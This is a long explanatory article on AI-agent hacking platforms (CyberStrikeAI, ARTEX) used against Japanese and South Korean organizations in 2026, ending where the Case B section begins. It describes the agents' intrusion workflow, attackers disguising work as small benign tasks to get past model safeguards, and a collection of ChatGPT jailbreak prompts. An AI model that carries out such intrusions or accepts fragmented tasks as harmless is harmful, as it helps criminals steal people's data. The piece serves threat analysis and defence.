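# CyberStrikeAI's 44 AI Agents and the October 2026 Attacks on Japanese Organizations

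## The autumn 2026 breaches in Japan and the servers Trend Micro examined

Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (*Not Only ARTEX*) analyzes three hacking operations against organizations in Japan. TrendAI, the company's enterprise security division, published it in October 2026. All three operations used AI, but to very different degrees. In Case A, the software CyberStrikeAI split the work among 44 AI agents, from the first survey of a target to the theft of its data. An AI agent is a language model that receives a task and tools, then chooses and carries out the steps. In Case B, people led the operation and used AI to plan and to build tools. In Case C, an experienced operator used AI only to help write tools and scripts.

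TrendAI labels the three as "AI-driven", "AI-assisted" and "limited AI assistance". The distinction mattered in Japan that month because "AI attacks" had become a common explanation for a series of very large data leaks.

### The leaks of September and October

Japanese companies must report a breach of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. In autumn 2026 the Commission released preliminary statistics from these reports for the first time, which Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) presents. Between April 1, when the Japanese fiscal year begins, and October 16, the Commission received 2,094 reports, compared with 1,256 in all of fiscal 2025. Monthly counts stayed below 200 through June, exceeded 200 in July and kept rising. By the end of September, the half-year total had slightly exceeded the total for fiscal 2025. Another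 830 reports arrived in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with three or four a day in fiscal 2025.

Most of the October incidents were much smaller than the ones that made the news. Of the 830 incidents, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people, 18 affected between one and ten million, and four affected more than ten million. About 260 million records leaked from April onward, more than twice the population of Japan, so many people must have been counted more than once.

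Many companies keep data with cloud providers, and a single attack on a provider can affect several of its customers, so the 830 reports are not a count of separate attacks. Companies also report a breach only after discovering it, which can be long after the break-in. Some of the October jump may come from companies that read the headlines, checked their own systems and found older breaches. Still, these factors do not explain the whole increase. TrendAI's *Deep Research* page separately counts incidents that Japanese organizations announced publicly. It lists 607 from January to September 2026, already more than the 594 in all of 2025.

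The Straits Times' *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026) listed Daiwa Securities, SoftBank and the convenience-store chain Lawson among the Japanese victims, while investigators in South Korea were looking into attacks on nine banks and two megachurches. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* that by October 12 Japan's ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space".

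Suspicion that AI was behind the attacks grew quickly. On October 8, Gonzalez (2026) wrote only that the attacks raised concerns about AI speeding up hacking, in *Companies in Japan, South Korea hit by major cyberattacks*. On October 13, News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argued that the Japanese language had once made the country's companies difficult targets for foreigners, and that AI had removed that protection. It put the number of records potentially exposed in the previous two weeks at more than 68 million. On October 16, the headline of Sim and Teo's *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (2026) used the phrase "AI-powered cyberattacks" without any hedge. Until then, much of the argument had rested on the timing and scale of the attacks, which were consistent with the use of AI but also with a larger number of ordinary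 criminals.

### What GMO found on the attackers' side

Better evidence came on October 19, when GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, a Japanese firm that tests clients' systems and investigates break-ins, published *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026). The firm had already inferred from forensic logs that AI was probably involved. It had since examined the servers from which the attackers worked and found ARTEX there.

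ARTEX is an autonomous AI system for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The techniques are largely the ones a criminal would use, and the software works just as well without the owner's permission.

The attackers used the infrastructure that GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae examined to target about 20 Japanese companies and almost no one outside Japan. Nine of them ran sites in the same industry. The American security company CrowdStrike had reported ARTEX in a campaign that began in late September against South Korean financial institutions. From both findings, GMO concluded that the attackers choose a country and an industry for each campaign and set up a separate machine to run it.

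GMO then used that idea to search for more machines, and found six, all using AI and all aimed at Japanese companies. Their main targets were:

- digital gifts and retail distribution
- education, gifts and printing
- loyalty-point gifts and marketing
- insurance and finance
- online shops, media and logistics
- online shops alone

Gifts and points appear repeatedly, perhaps because thieves can quickly turn them into money, though GMO doesn't explain why. The six servers are good evidence that the first was not an isolated case, but weaker evidence for the theory about countries and industries, because GMO was looking for servers that fitted it.

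Of the Japanese companies that GMO confirmed as targets, eight had already announced data leaks in September or October. GMO takes this to mean that one group of attackers caused several of the breaches. This is plausible, but a company on one attacker's target list can lose its data to another attacker, and GMO's post does not trace any of the eight companies' stolen data to a particular server. The post's title says, in effect, that GMO confirmed AI as the source of many of the recent intrusions, which is a bold claim because eight companies are few compared with 830 reports. GMO was more careful in the text, where it limited its conclusions to what it could observe and said it was still investigating whether the attackers had targeted countries other than Japan and South Korea. It passed its data to law enforcement.

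A wider search has since made the general suspicion much stronger. JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to computer security incidents in Japan, began an investigation with foreign security firms in early October. According to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026), the investigation found around 1,000 suspect servers that had been online since October and is tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most hosted AI platforms such as ARTEX. The servers appeared to be searching for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files, which hold a system's settings and sometimes its passwords. They may have had targets all over the world, so they can't be matched one for one with the Japanese leaks, but they do show that the seven servers GMO examined were part of much wider activity.

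### How an intrusion runs

Break-ins aimed at data tend to go through the same stages, whether a person or a program carries them out. An AI that runs "the whole workflow" handles all of these stages.

An attacker starts with reconnaissance, which means finding out which of the target's systems are reachable from the internet and what software they run. The attacker then looks for weaknesses in those systems, such as a flaw that the software's maker has fixed but the owner hasn't patched, a management page open to the public, or default credentials (the username and password a product ships with) that the owner never changed. Many of these leads turn out to be wrong, so the attacker tests them. This testing is called validation activity, and evidence of it in the Japanese attacks does not by itself show that anyone got into an organization's systems.

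If the weakness is real, the attacker exploits it to gain access. A restart or a new password can end that access, so attackers usually try to secure a way back in, which is called persistence. They also need command and control, a channel for directing the systems they have compromised. From there they can look for more passwords, reach other machines and copy the data out. A legitimate penetration test also ends with a written report, which is what the client pays for. Criminals have no such client, but Case A still included reports because CyberStrikeAI is a penetration testing tool and produces them automatically.

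Each stage involves a lot of tedious work, such as reading one tool's output, deciding what to try next, starting another tool and recording the result. A language model by itself can only advise on this work. An agent platform is software that lets the model carry it out by assigning tasks to AI agents, connecting them to tools and collecting the results. It can also pass the results of one stage to the agent responsible for the next, so a person no longer has to sit at the keyboard for every step. An attacker who asks a chatbot to write a script and then runs it by hand still has to connect the steps, so human working hours limit how many targets the attacker can handle.

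### The three server environments

TrendAI's evidence, like GMO's, comes from the attackers' own machines. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three exposed server environments, which held reconnaissance and attack tools, scripts, target lists, results, logs and command histories. They ranged from workspaces that skilled people used largely by hand to a platform that automated the entire workflow, including command and control.

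Files from an attacker's server are unusually good evidence of how much AI did. A victim's logs record only the activity that reached the victim, and a fast, methodical attack can look much the same in them whether an agent or a well-written script produced it. The attacker's server can also hold the plan, the tools, records of failed attempts and targets the attacker never reached. In Case A, the server held a report for each of at least 19 organizations that underwent validation activity, at least 16 of them in Japan. The reports all followed one fixed format and included an index of evidence.

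Researchers could study these servers because they were exposed, and a more careful operator would presumably have left less to find. The three environments are so not a fair sample of the attacks on Japan, and nobody can work out from them what share of the 2,094 reports involved AI. The dates also only partly match the October wave. According to The Hacker News, Case A was concentrated in a short period in October, but Case B ran for 24 days in August and September, and the operator of Case C had been running campaigns since January.

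Trend Micro limits its analysis to three attack infrastructures that its researchers examined independently, and discusses them alongside the ARTEX cases that GMO and CrowdStrike had already reported. The researchers confirm that attackers are using AI against Japanese organizations. They add that attackers use it in different ways, but still get in through the same old weaknesses of outdated systems exposed to the internet and misconfigurations.

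Trend Micro found no evidence that the three operations shared an operator. It does not know which AI models the attackers used or, according to The Hacker News, the full geographic reach of the attacks. Although the cases were selected because they involved attacks on Japan, the operator of Case A had also targeted organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and the target lists in Case C included organizations in Europe, Qatar and Colombia.

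The authors are Joseph C. Chen, a staff researcher at TrendAI, and Bakuei Matsukawa, a principal threat researcher there. The Japanese version is dated October 23, 2026. The English version was online by October 27, when The Hacker News quoted it. It may well have come out on October 23 too, since TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) gives that publication date and links to the English page.

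Trend Micro sells defenses against these attacks. On October 12, before the analysis appeared, TrendAI (2026) issued a press release about the surge of incidents in Japan, and the Japanese web page that carries the analysis also advertises a webinar on the leaks and the countermeasures the company recommends. GMO also offers penetration tests and incident response alongside its findings. These commercial interests are a reason for caution about either firm's advice to worried companies, but less of a reason to distrust the case descriptions. Trend Micro reported that people were in charge of two of the three cases it published, which a vendor that only wanted to frighten customers with AI would be unlikely to do.

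## Where CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX came from

The operator of Case A did not have to write an agent platform, because CyberStrikeAI was already free to download from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ARTEX, the tool that GMO found on servers used to target Japanese companies, was also free on GitHub until October. Each came from a Chinese developer who presented it as a tool for research and learning, and each was found on attackers' machines within a few months of its release.

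### What CyberStrikeAI adds to ordinary hacking tools

A developer who goes by Ed1s0nZ wrote CyberStrikeAI in the programming language Go. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for signs of attacks, quotes the project's own description in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. The description lists more than 100 security tools, an "intelligent orchestration engine", predefined roles, a skills system and a way of managing results. The platform also has a dashboard.

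The 100 tools are the least original part. Penetration testers have long had programs that list the services running on a machine, compare them with known flaws or guess passwords. Each program has its own settings and output format, which is largely why connecting them by hand is tedious.

The orchestration engine takes over most of that work. According to the project's page on SourceForge, a site that distributes open-source software, users direct the engine in ordinary language or with written policies. The engine then handles reconnaissance, scanning, exploitation and reporting "without manual sequencing of tools". A language model reads the request and picks a tool, then the engine runs it and returns the output to the model, which picks the next one. The platform connects to its tools through the Model Context Protocol, according to GitHub's *CyberStrikeAI* page. This common standard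 for connecting models to other software makes it fairly easy to add tools.

Each role has its own instructions and set of permitted tools, so an agent that surveys a target doesn't need access to the tools for breaking in. Skills hold testing strategies that the model can use when it plans, the sort of knowledge a tester otherwise gains over years of practice. The engine mainly saves an operator time, while the skills also make up for some of what the operator doesn't know.

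The platform also stores and combines the results and shows the current state of the work on a dashboard, so one person can follow several jobs at once. The GitHub page advertises an "auditable, traceable" environment for security teams, which suits testers who have to report to a client.

An operator still has to choose targets, set up a server, pay for access to a language model and decide whether to believe the findings. But setting up the server takes about as long for fifty targets as for one, and the platform does much of the work that used to grow with the number of targets. The operator of Case A also divided that work among 44 agents.

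### The FortiGate campaign

Ed1s0nZ added the first CyberStrikeAI code to GitHub on November 8, 2025, and for some weeks Team Cymru saw few servers running it. Between January 20 and February 26, 2026, the company counted 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI. They were easy to recognize because the servers returned a banner with the product's name to anyone who scanned them. Nine of the addresses were in China, six in Singapore, three in the United States, and one each in Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland.

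Team Cymru calls this "a sharp increase in operational usage", which is a little strong. The 21 addresses were not all active at once, and only 11 were still running the platform in the last four days of the count. A scan also can't distinguish a criminal's server from one rented briefly by a student or a professional tester. But it misses any server behind a firewall, so the real number of installations was probably higher.

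One of the 21 addresses certainly belonged to an attacker, and it was the reason Team Cymru had started looking. Amazon's threat intelligence team had been investigating attacks on FortiGate devices, which are firewalls made by the American company Fortinet. A firewall is an edge device, which stands between an internal network and the internet, so an intruder who controls one is well placed to go further. The Hacker News reported that Amazon found the attacker had used AI services including DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, and had compromised over 600 of these devices in 55 countries. Amazon shared an address that the attacker had used for mass scanning. Team Cymru looked it up in its own records and found the CyberStrikeAI banner, as well as traffic between that address and FortiGate devices.

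This places CyberStrikeAI on the server that did the scanning. It doesn't establish how many of the 600 devices the attacker broke into with CyberStrikeAI, or whether the platform did anything beyond finding them. The Hacker News wrote that the attacker used the platform "to execute the attacks", but traffic records can't establish that because they list only which machines exchanged data and when, not what the data was.

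### Ed1s0nZ and the Chinese government

Team Cymru also looked into the developer and assesses, on two main grounds, that Ed1s0nZ has "some ties to the Chinese government".

On December 19, 2025, Ed1s0nZ submitted CyberStrikeAI to the Starlink Project, run by Knownsec 404, part of the Chinese security company Knownsec. More than 12,000 of Knownsec's internal documents leaked in late 2025, and the American firm DomainTools concluded from them that Knownsec works for China's army and its Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service.

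Then, on January 5, 2026, Ed1s0nZ added an award to their GitHub profile, a second-level prize for individual contributions in 2024 to the CNNVD. The Ministry of State Security oversees this national database of software vulnerabilities, and security researchers suspect that the ministry uses it to learn of flaws before the public does. Ed1s0nZ later deleted the mention of the award, which Team Cymru interprets as an attempt to hide the connection.

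These facts support the word "some" but not much more. A developer who wants people to use a new tool will naturally submit it to a well-known security company's project. The award is better evidence, because Ed1s0nZ reported flaws to a body under the intelligence service, but reporting a flaw for a prize does not show that the developer took orders. The deletion could be concealment or a reaction to unwelcome attention. Team Cymru nevertheless sees "a high likelihood" that Chinese state hackers may use the tool. They may well, but mainly because it is free and works in Chinese, which would be true whoever wrote it.

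Ed1s0nZ says that everything on the account is "purely for research and learning". Some of the other projects there are defensive. VigilantEye watches databases for leaks of phone numbers and identity card numbers, and another tool puts invisible watermarks in documents. PrivHunterAI and InfiltrateX look for flaws that let users gain privileges they shouldn't have, which is useful to both testers and attackers. The account also has a collection of prompts for getting around ChatGPT's restrictions and ransomware called banana_blackmail. Publishing ransomware makes the statement harder to believe, although it is possible to write ransomware in order to study it.

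Ed1s0nZ's connections, whatever they are, provide little evidence about who is using CyberStrikeAI. The best-documented user in early 2026 was the FortiGate attacker, who investigators thought spoke Russian. The phrase "Chinese tool" in a report on Case A is therefore not good evidence that the operator was Chinese, let alone working for the state.

### ARTEX, from a beginner to state hackers

ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026 under the account name Autumn-27. The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). The developer said ARTEX was for learning and research, and for helping organizations test systems they were authorized to test.

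ARTEX is a different program from CyberStrikeAI, though it does a similar job. *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは* (村田, 2026) describes how it works, using an analysis by the South Korean security company AhnLab. The user enters a target, an objective and the limits of what ARTEX may do. One agent organizes the objectives, a second decides on the next task, and a third runs the tools. The second agent then looks at the result and decides again. AhnLab tested ARTEX on an isolated network with instructions about as simple as "break into the target", and it ran commands on a web server without further human help.

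CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on October 7, gave the first detailed account of ARTEX's abuse. Like the operators TrendAI studied, this attacker had left folders open to the internet. The folders contained ARTEX configuration files and session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. Claude Code can also run other companies' models, and some of this attacker's sessions used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, so the use of Claude Code alone doesn't show which model the attacker used.

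The attacker seems to have been a beginner. *当黑客也开始“有问题问AI”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes one session in which the attacker asked Claude where people usually sell leaked South Korean data. In another, the attacker asked for help turning the ARTEX break-ins into material for a security researcher's résumé, and supplied a name, age, school and contact details. These details could be false, although that would be odd for a résumé. CrowdStrike thinks the suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

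At least seven South Korean institutions had data leaks. At Shinhan Bank, the attacker got past the login of a service for loan brokers and took the names, phone numbers, incomes and credit limits of about 25,000 customers. KB Kookmin Bank lost the data of 119 people and Hana Bank that of 89. The FBI's alert of November 13, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), puts the total for the campaign at about 67,000 people. The FBI calls the attacks financially motivated, whereas Bot Mutiny's summary of the session records says the attacker had no specific plan for making money. Both can be true if the attacker stole the data first and then asked a chatbot where to sell it.

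Two weeks later Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese government, had also used ARTEX. The group has been stealing data since 2021. From September 2026 it used ARTEX against organizations in government, defense, finance and other fields, and in an attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise. According to Greig, the group several times gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, although most of its attempts failed. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused the tool to speed up "their existing workflows". One was Salt Typhoon, which American agencies blame for breaching at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024.

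Within about four months of the program's release, a novice trying to build a résumé and some of the most capable hackers in the world had used the same free tool. Storm-0940 already knew how to break into companies, and the tool made it faster. The attacker in the South Korean case probably couldn't have done it without the tool, though nobody can know what that person would have managed with Claude Code alone.

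### What withdrawing ARTEX achieved

On October 8, the day after CrowdStrike's report, Autumn-27 said that criminals had misused ARTEX, denied any connection to the attacks and withdrew the code. The project would become closed source, with no further public versions or updates.

ARTEX had already been widely copied. On GitHub anyone can make a fork, a copy of a project that stays online under another account and that its new owner can change. Huxiu counted hundreds of ARTEX forks by October 10 and also found a Korean-language version. On October 15 AhnLab reported that several people were modifying the code and passing it on. In November Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to some of the people distributing it, and the title of his newsletter, *I’m not going to remove the repository* (2026), suggests that requests to stop were being refused. There is also a commercial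 edition, ARTEX PRO. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that at least one copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for somebody else, so people who download it, whether to attack others or to test their own company, may be letting a stranger into their machines.

The number of installations rose after the withdrawal. AhnLab had found about 600 public addresses running ARTEX by mid-October. By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 exposed consoles, the pages from which users control it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) gives the largest figure, 8,427 exposed consoles in data collected between June 1 and November 24. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after October 8.

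That is 90 percent, but it doesn't mean the withdrawal made things worse. The last figure counts every console seen over almost six months, including ones that had since disappeared, so it isn't comparable with the earlier two. CrowdStrike's report and the withdrawal also came a day apart, and the report made ARTEX famous. Many of the new consoles must belong to researchers who were curious about it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of some 1,400 instances were running alongside other malicious tools, but a professional tester's server would hold many of the same programs. The counts do show that the withdrawal didn't make ARTEX hard to get.

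The code is also likely to stay useful for some time without its author. A conventional attack program loses value as software makers fix the flaws it relies on, but much of the judgment in ARTEX comes from a language model that the user chooses. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and a program like ARTEX to the rest of the car. Someone with an abandoned copy can switch to a better model every few months, and the people who maintain forks can replace the other parts of the program.

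### Whether such tools should be public

People usually justify publishing attack software by saying that defenders need it. A company that runs CyberStrikeAI against its own systems can find an unpatched server before a criminal does, and a small company may not be able to afford to hire a tester. Open code also helps people study attacks. AhnLab could try ARTEX on an isolated network because it was available, and Team Cymru could find CyberStrikeAI servers because the software came with a recognizable banner.

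Neither tool contains much that was secret. Microsoft found that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques and uses common tools that existed before it, as Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*. Supporters can cite this in the tools' defense, but the defense is limited because, if all the parts were already available, combining them mostly gives a skilled tester convenience, while it gives an unskilled person a new ability. Meyers told ABC News that "now you only need the intent to be successful".

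Unskilled defenders also benefit, such as the only IT employee at a small manufacturer. But that employee needs permission to run a test, must avoid breaking the systems the company depends on, and must then fix whatever the test finds, which no agent platform of this kind does for them. An attacker can skip all three and needs only one of the findings to be real. How much defenders benefit therefore depends on how much they can repair, and for many organizations that was already the bottleneck before AI.

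Nobody knows how many people use CyberStrikeAI for security testing and how many use it for break-ins. Investigators write reports about break-ins, but nobody writes one about a test that led a company to patch a server. DEV.co's *CyberStrikeAI* listing records about 5,000 stars, which are GitHub's version of bookmarks, and 813 forks, but those figures don't show what anyone did with the code. The listing describes CyberStrikeAI as a platform for "authorized security operations" with human oversight. That is sensible advice, but anyone who has the source code can ignore it and remove any safeguard.

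The two developers responded differently to the first reports of abuse, which allows a rough comparison. Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX within a day of CrowdStrike's report, while CyberStrikeAI was still on GitHub months after Team Cymru's report. Attackers kept using both. The operator of Case A ran CyberStrikeAI in October, and *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, lists both among the tools the agency has seen attackers use. CyberStrikeAI's Apache 2.0 license permanently allows anyone who has a copy to change the tool and pass it on, so withdrawing it now would probably achieve as little as withdrawing ARTEX did.

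A developer has real control only before the first release. Ed1s0nZ or Autumn-27 could have given the code only to testers they had vetted, though this would have meant fewer users and less outside scrutiny. After release, the companies that supply the models hold most of the remaining control, since an agent platform can do very little without a model. Even their control is incomplete. CrowdStrike believes that the attacker in the South Korean case reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, which would make it harder for DeepSeek to identify the customer.

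## How the work was divided among 44 AI agents

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, acquired CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The operator of Case A used the tool briefly in October. In late November, ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version because attackers had abused it, but independent forks are still online.

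Trend Micro describes the Case A platform as an agent harness (software around a language model) that handles the whole process. The Hacker News lists the stages the operator had automated, from reconnaissance to reporting. This list doesn't show what happened to each target, and the figures the article quotes from TrendAI go only as far as validation.

### From the first scan to the written report

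During reconnaissance, scanning programs can list a company's machines and the software on them, but somebody has to read the list, which may run to thousands of lines, and notice a forgotten, outdated test server. An agent can do this reading. CyberStrikeAI groups the work into projects and keeps a shared store of facts for each one, including the targets, their systems and notes on logins. It adds these facts to the instructions of agents that start later, so they don't have to survey the company again.

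The Hacker News doesn't say how many organizations the agents surveyed and then dropped. TrendAI's count of 19 includes only organizations that reached validation and that the researchers could identify, so the agents may have surveyed many more.

The agent that looks for weaknesses passes on a list of leads, some of them false. For example, a server may show an old version number even after its owner has installed the fix. The Hacker News doesn't name a product or flaw for Case A, but it mentions default credentials on a map server in Case B and several makes of edge device in Case C.

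Agents can do more than work through a list of known flaws. The Hacker News reports that in November CSIRT Italia, the Italian government's incident response team, described campaigns in which agents combined low-impact weaknesses into complex attacks. A human tester with a deadline would often give such weaknesses low priority. But the Italian and Swiss warnings that month covered CyberStrikeAI together with ARTEX and similar tools, so they are evidence of what this kind of software can do, but only indirect evidence about Case A.

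Case A has the best evidence for validation. An agent tests one lead and records the answer with the output that supports it. CyberStrikeAI tracks the status and severity of each weakness, so the exploitation agents can start with the confirmed ones. Language models sometimes misread a tool's output and take an error page for a success. Every later agent wastes time on a false lead that gets through, and probably nobody looks again at a real one if an agent wrongly rejects it.

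If an exploitation agent gets into a machine, it passes on that access, perhaps with a username and password it found there. The Hacker News includes exploitation in the automated workflow but doesn't report how many attempts were made or how many succeeded.

The next stages are command and control, and persistence. In older operations, a person types the commands sent to a compromised machine, but an agent platform can read the output and choose the next command. The best evidence that this works comes from another campaign, in which the Russian security company Kaspersky found attackers using CyberStrikeAI against the education sector in Africa and Latin America. They used it after breaking in and went on to full domain compromise, meaning control of the system that manages an organization's accounts and computers. Kaspersky's researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, wrote that the attackers'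 implant on a victim's machine "ceases to be a simple tool for executing the operator's commands". The later stages of the workflow can therefore succeed against real organizations, though this doesn't show that they did in Case A.

An agent that steals data has to decide which files are worth taking, which is harder than copying them. Finding customer records among hundreds of databases used to require a person who could guess what the database names meant, including any in Japanese. The agent passes on the files and a record of where they came from. The Hacker News lists what the intruder took in one Case B break-in, including land records and email, but gives no such list for Case A.

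In the last stage, an agent turns the results into a report. TrendAI concluded that the 19 reports on the server were "outputs of a structured process run by the platform". An operator who can't follow 44 agents needs something like this. SourceForge lists search and severity scoring among CyberStrikeAI's functions, so an operator could find the targets with the most serious weaknesses and start with those. Criminals also sell each other access to companies, and a report could help them sell it, though in Case A this is only a guess.

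According to TECH+, the platform could also generate input forms and fake login pages in Japanese, a function that doesn't fit neatly into this sequence. An attacker who gets a password through a fake login page may not need a software flaw. Current language models write good Japanese, so the function is technically unremarkable, but it is an example of the lost language barrier that News On Japan wrote about in October. The Hacker News likewise reports only that the platform could make such pages, and doesn't mention any that went online or anyone who entered a password into one.

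### Why the platform uses many agents

CyberStrikeAI can also run with a single agent, which could in principle do all of this work, but a language model can take in only so much text at once and tends to overlook things as the text grows. A single agent working on 19 organizations would have to keep each one's scans, failed attempts and half-finished ideas separate, while an agent with one task at one company can start with a short brief.

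CyberStrikeAI comes with more than 100 tools, and a model that has to choose among all of them will choose badly more often than one that sees only the ten it needs. An agent that can't use the attack tools also can't accidentally break something with them during the survey, which matters to an honest tester and to an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed.

Trend Micro's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* predicts that attackers will increasingly rely on specialized agents directed by software. Attacks that took a team days or weeks could then take hours, and attackers could copy the agents to work on several targets at once. Case A was organized this way, but it's harder to tell whether it was as fast as predicted, since "a short period" could mean a day or two weeks. CyberStrikeAI's queue also runs batched tasks one after another, so the platform doesn't necessarily attack many companies at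 the same time, though it can still get through a lot of work overnight.

Small tasks can also help an attacker get past a model's safeguards. The same Trend Micro page mentions a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which the operators disguised their activity as small, benign tasks for Claude. A model that would refuse to steal from a company may agree to compare a version number with a list. A platform with specialized agents already divides work into small tasks, so it may get past some safeguards even if nobody designed it to. The model used in Case A is unknown, so nobody can check whether this happened there.

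Someone or something then has to put the pieces back together. BestHub's *Exploring CyberStrikeAI* describes three ways in which the platform can direct its agents:

- A coordinator delegates tasks to several sub-agents, which BestHub considers suitable for large jobs.
- A planner writes a plan, an executor follows it, and a replanner changes it according to the results.
- A supervisor decides during the work which agent should go next.

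A coordinator with many sub-agents would suit Case A best, but that is an inference from the number of agents.

In all of these arrangements, an agent has to summarize its results before passing them on, and it may leave out a detail that the next agent needs. Errors also accumulate. If each of the seven handovers between eight stages had a 90 percent chance of going right, a made-up figure, all seven would go right only 48 percent of the time. An agent can often recover from a bad handover by checking again, but the risk of accumulated errors is why such a platform validates results and keeps evidence.

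Agents can also interfere with each other. If two of them try passwords on the same account, they may lock it and alert the owner. Every agent also has to read its instructions and the shared facts before it starts work, and the coordinator has to read what all of them send back. The operator has to pay for the computing power this takes or steal it, as the operator of Case B seems to have tried to do. Beyond some point, adding an agent costs more than it brings in. Nothing suggests that 44 is the best number or that the operator tested any other.

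### What the number 44 counts

The number 44 could refer to the agents available on the platform or to those that took part in the attacks. The Hacker News writes of "delegating the work among 44 agents", and TECH+ also writes that the attackers had 44 agents share the work, which suggests that all 44 took part. But The Hacker News doesn't name any of the agents or say how many worked on each stage.

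BestHub counted 12 standard roles in CyberStrikeAI, fewer than the 44 agents TrendAI counted. The roles included penetration testing, testing programming interfaces, and "capture the flag" hacking contests. Newer versions may well have included more, since the project had about 4,600 stars on GitHub when BestHub wrote this and later passed 7,400. Users can also write their own roles. The operator may have done so, or may have used one of the more than 1,300 forks, which other people were free to change. TrendAI may also have counted sub-agents, which the platform handles separately from roles.

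The 44 agents are most likely those defined on the server. A working platform starts and stops agents as tasks come up, so the number active would change from hour to hour, whereas a saved list has a fixed length. If this is right, some of the 44 may have played no part in the attacks on Japan.

The number of agents is a poor measure of how dangerous the operation was. One model can run all 44 agents with different instructions, and an operator can turn one agent into five by dividing its instructions. A platform with ten well-designed agents and a better model could do more damage.

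### Organizations tested, breached and robbed

TrendAI counted at least 19 organizations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The Hacker News doesn't say whether that count includes the operator's targets in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Users of the first ARTEX server GMO examined targeted a similar number, about 20 Japanese companies.

Agents can validate a weakness without breaching the organization, and an attacker who gains access may not copy any data. The published figures for Case A show that weaknesses were validated at 19 organizations, but they don't show a breach or a theft at any particular one. A report on a company isn't proof of either, because a penetration testing platform also generates reports on companies where it finds nothing.

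Some breaches are still plausible. An operator who automates persistence and data theft presumably means to use them, and Kaspersky's case shows that CyberStrikeAI can be effective after a break-in. Testing can also amount to a break-in, because the surest way to confirm that a default password works is to log in with it. An agent that does so has gained access, even if it only records the result and moves on. A company on the list would need to see its entry in the evidence index and check its own logs to know how far the agents got.

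The agents probably did not break into all 19 targets, though. The AI-run campaign of 2025 succeeded in only "a small number of cases", according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025), but its targets included large technology companies and government agencies, which may be better defended than the average Japanese web shop. Models have also improved a great deal since then, so that campaign is a weak guide to the success rate in Case A. Most of Storm-0940's attempts with ARTEX also failed.

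The headlines made it easy to misunderstand what the agents did. TECH+'s headline said that 44 AI agents had automated attacks on Japanese organizations "from reconnaissance to information theft". That is a fair description of the workflow, but people who read only the headline will probably think the agents stole data from those organizations. The article itself describes the 19 organizations as targets of vulnerability validation. *CyberStrikeAI 44 AI Agents Target Japanese Organizations* (Jungco, 2026) accurately uses the verb "target" but presents the software as the attacker, as does the headline in The Hacker News. *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) focuses on the hackers, and the article's summary mentions old systems and weak security. But "three cyberattacks" is also misleading, since Case A alone involved at least 19 organizations. Three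 of the four headlines include the number 44 and none includes 19, though the number of organizations is more useful for judging harm.

### What the operator still had to do

Besides setting up the platform, a person must have directed it at Japanese organizations, or given the agents an instruction that led them there, because so many Japanese targets are hard to explain otherwise. A person also had to decide what to do with any stolen data, because CyberStrikeAI has no function for selling it.

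The operator may have done very little between the start and the finished reports. CyberStrikeAI accepts a queue of tasks, so a person could enter a list of companies in the evening and read the results in the morning. But the project's description, quoted by The Hacker News, includes "human oversight" and "replay" among the things the platform connects, so the operator could also have reviewed each step or approved only the break-ins. The uniformity of the reports is good evidence that the platform wrote them, but it doesn't show whether a person intervened.

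The operator's skill is just as uncertain. CSIRT Italia warns that agents give even attackers "with little structure" results that used to require skilled people, and the uniform reports in Case A could have come from a beginner or from an expert who wanted to save time. The operator left the server exposed, as a beginner might, but so did the experienced operator of Case C.

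## The two operations led by people, and how all three compare

A person led Case B and used a language model to speed up planning and tool building. The operation lasted 24 days and ended before Case A began. In Case C, AI did even less, and the operator was active for most of the year.

### Case B's map server

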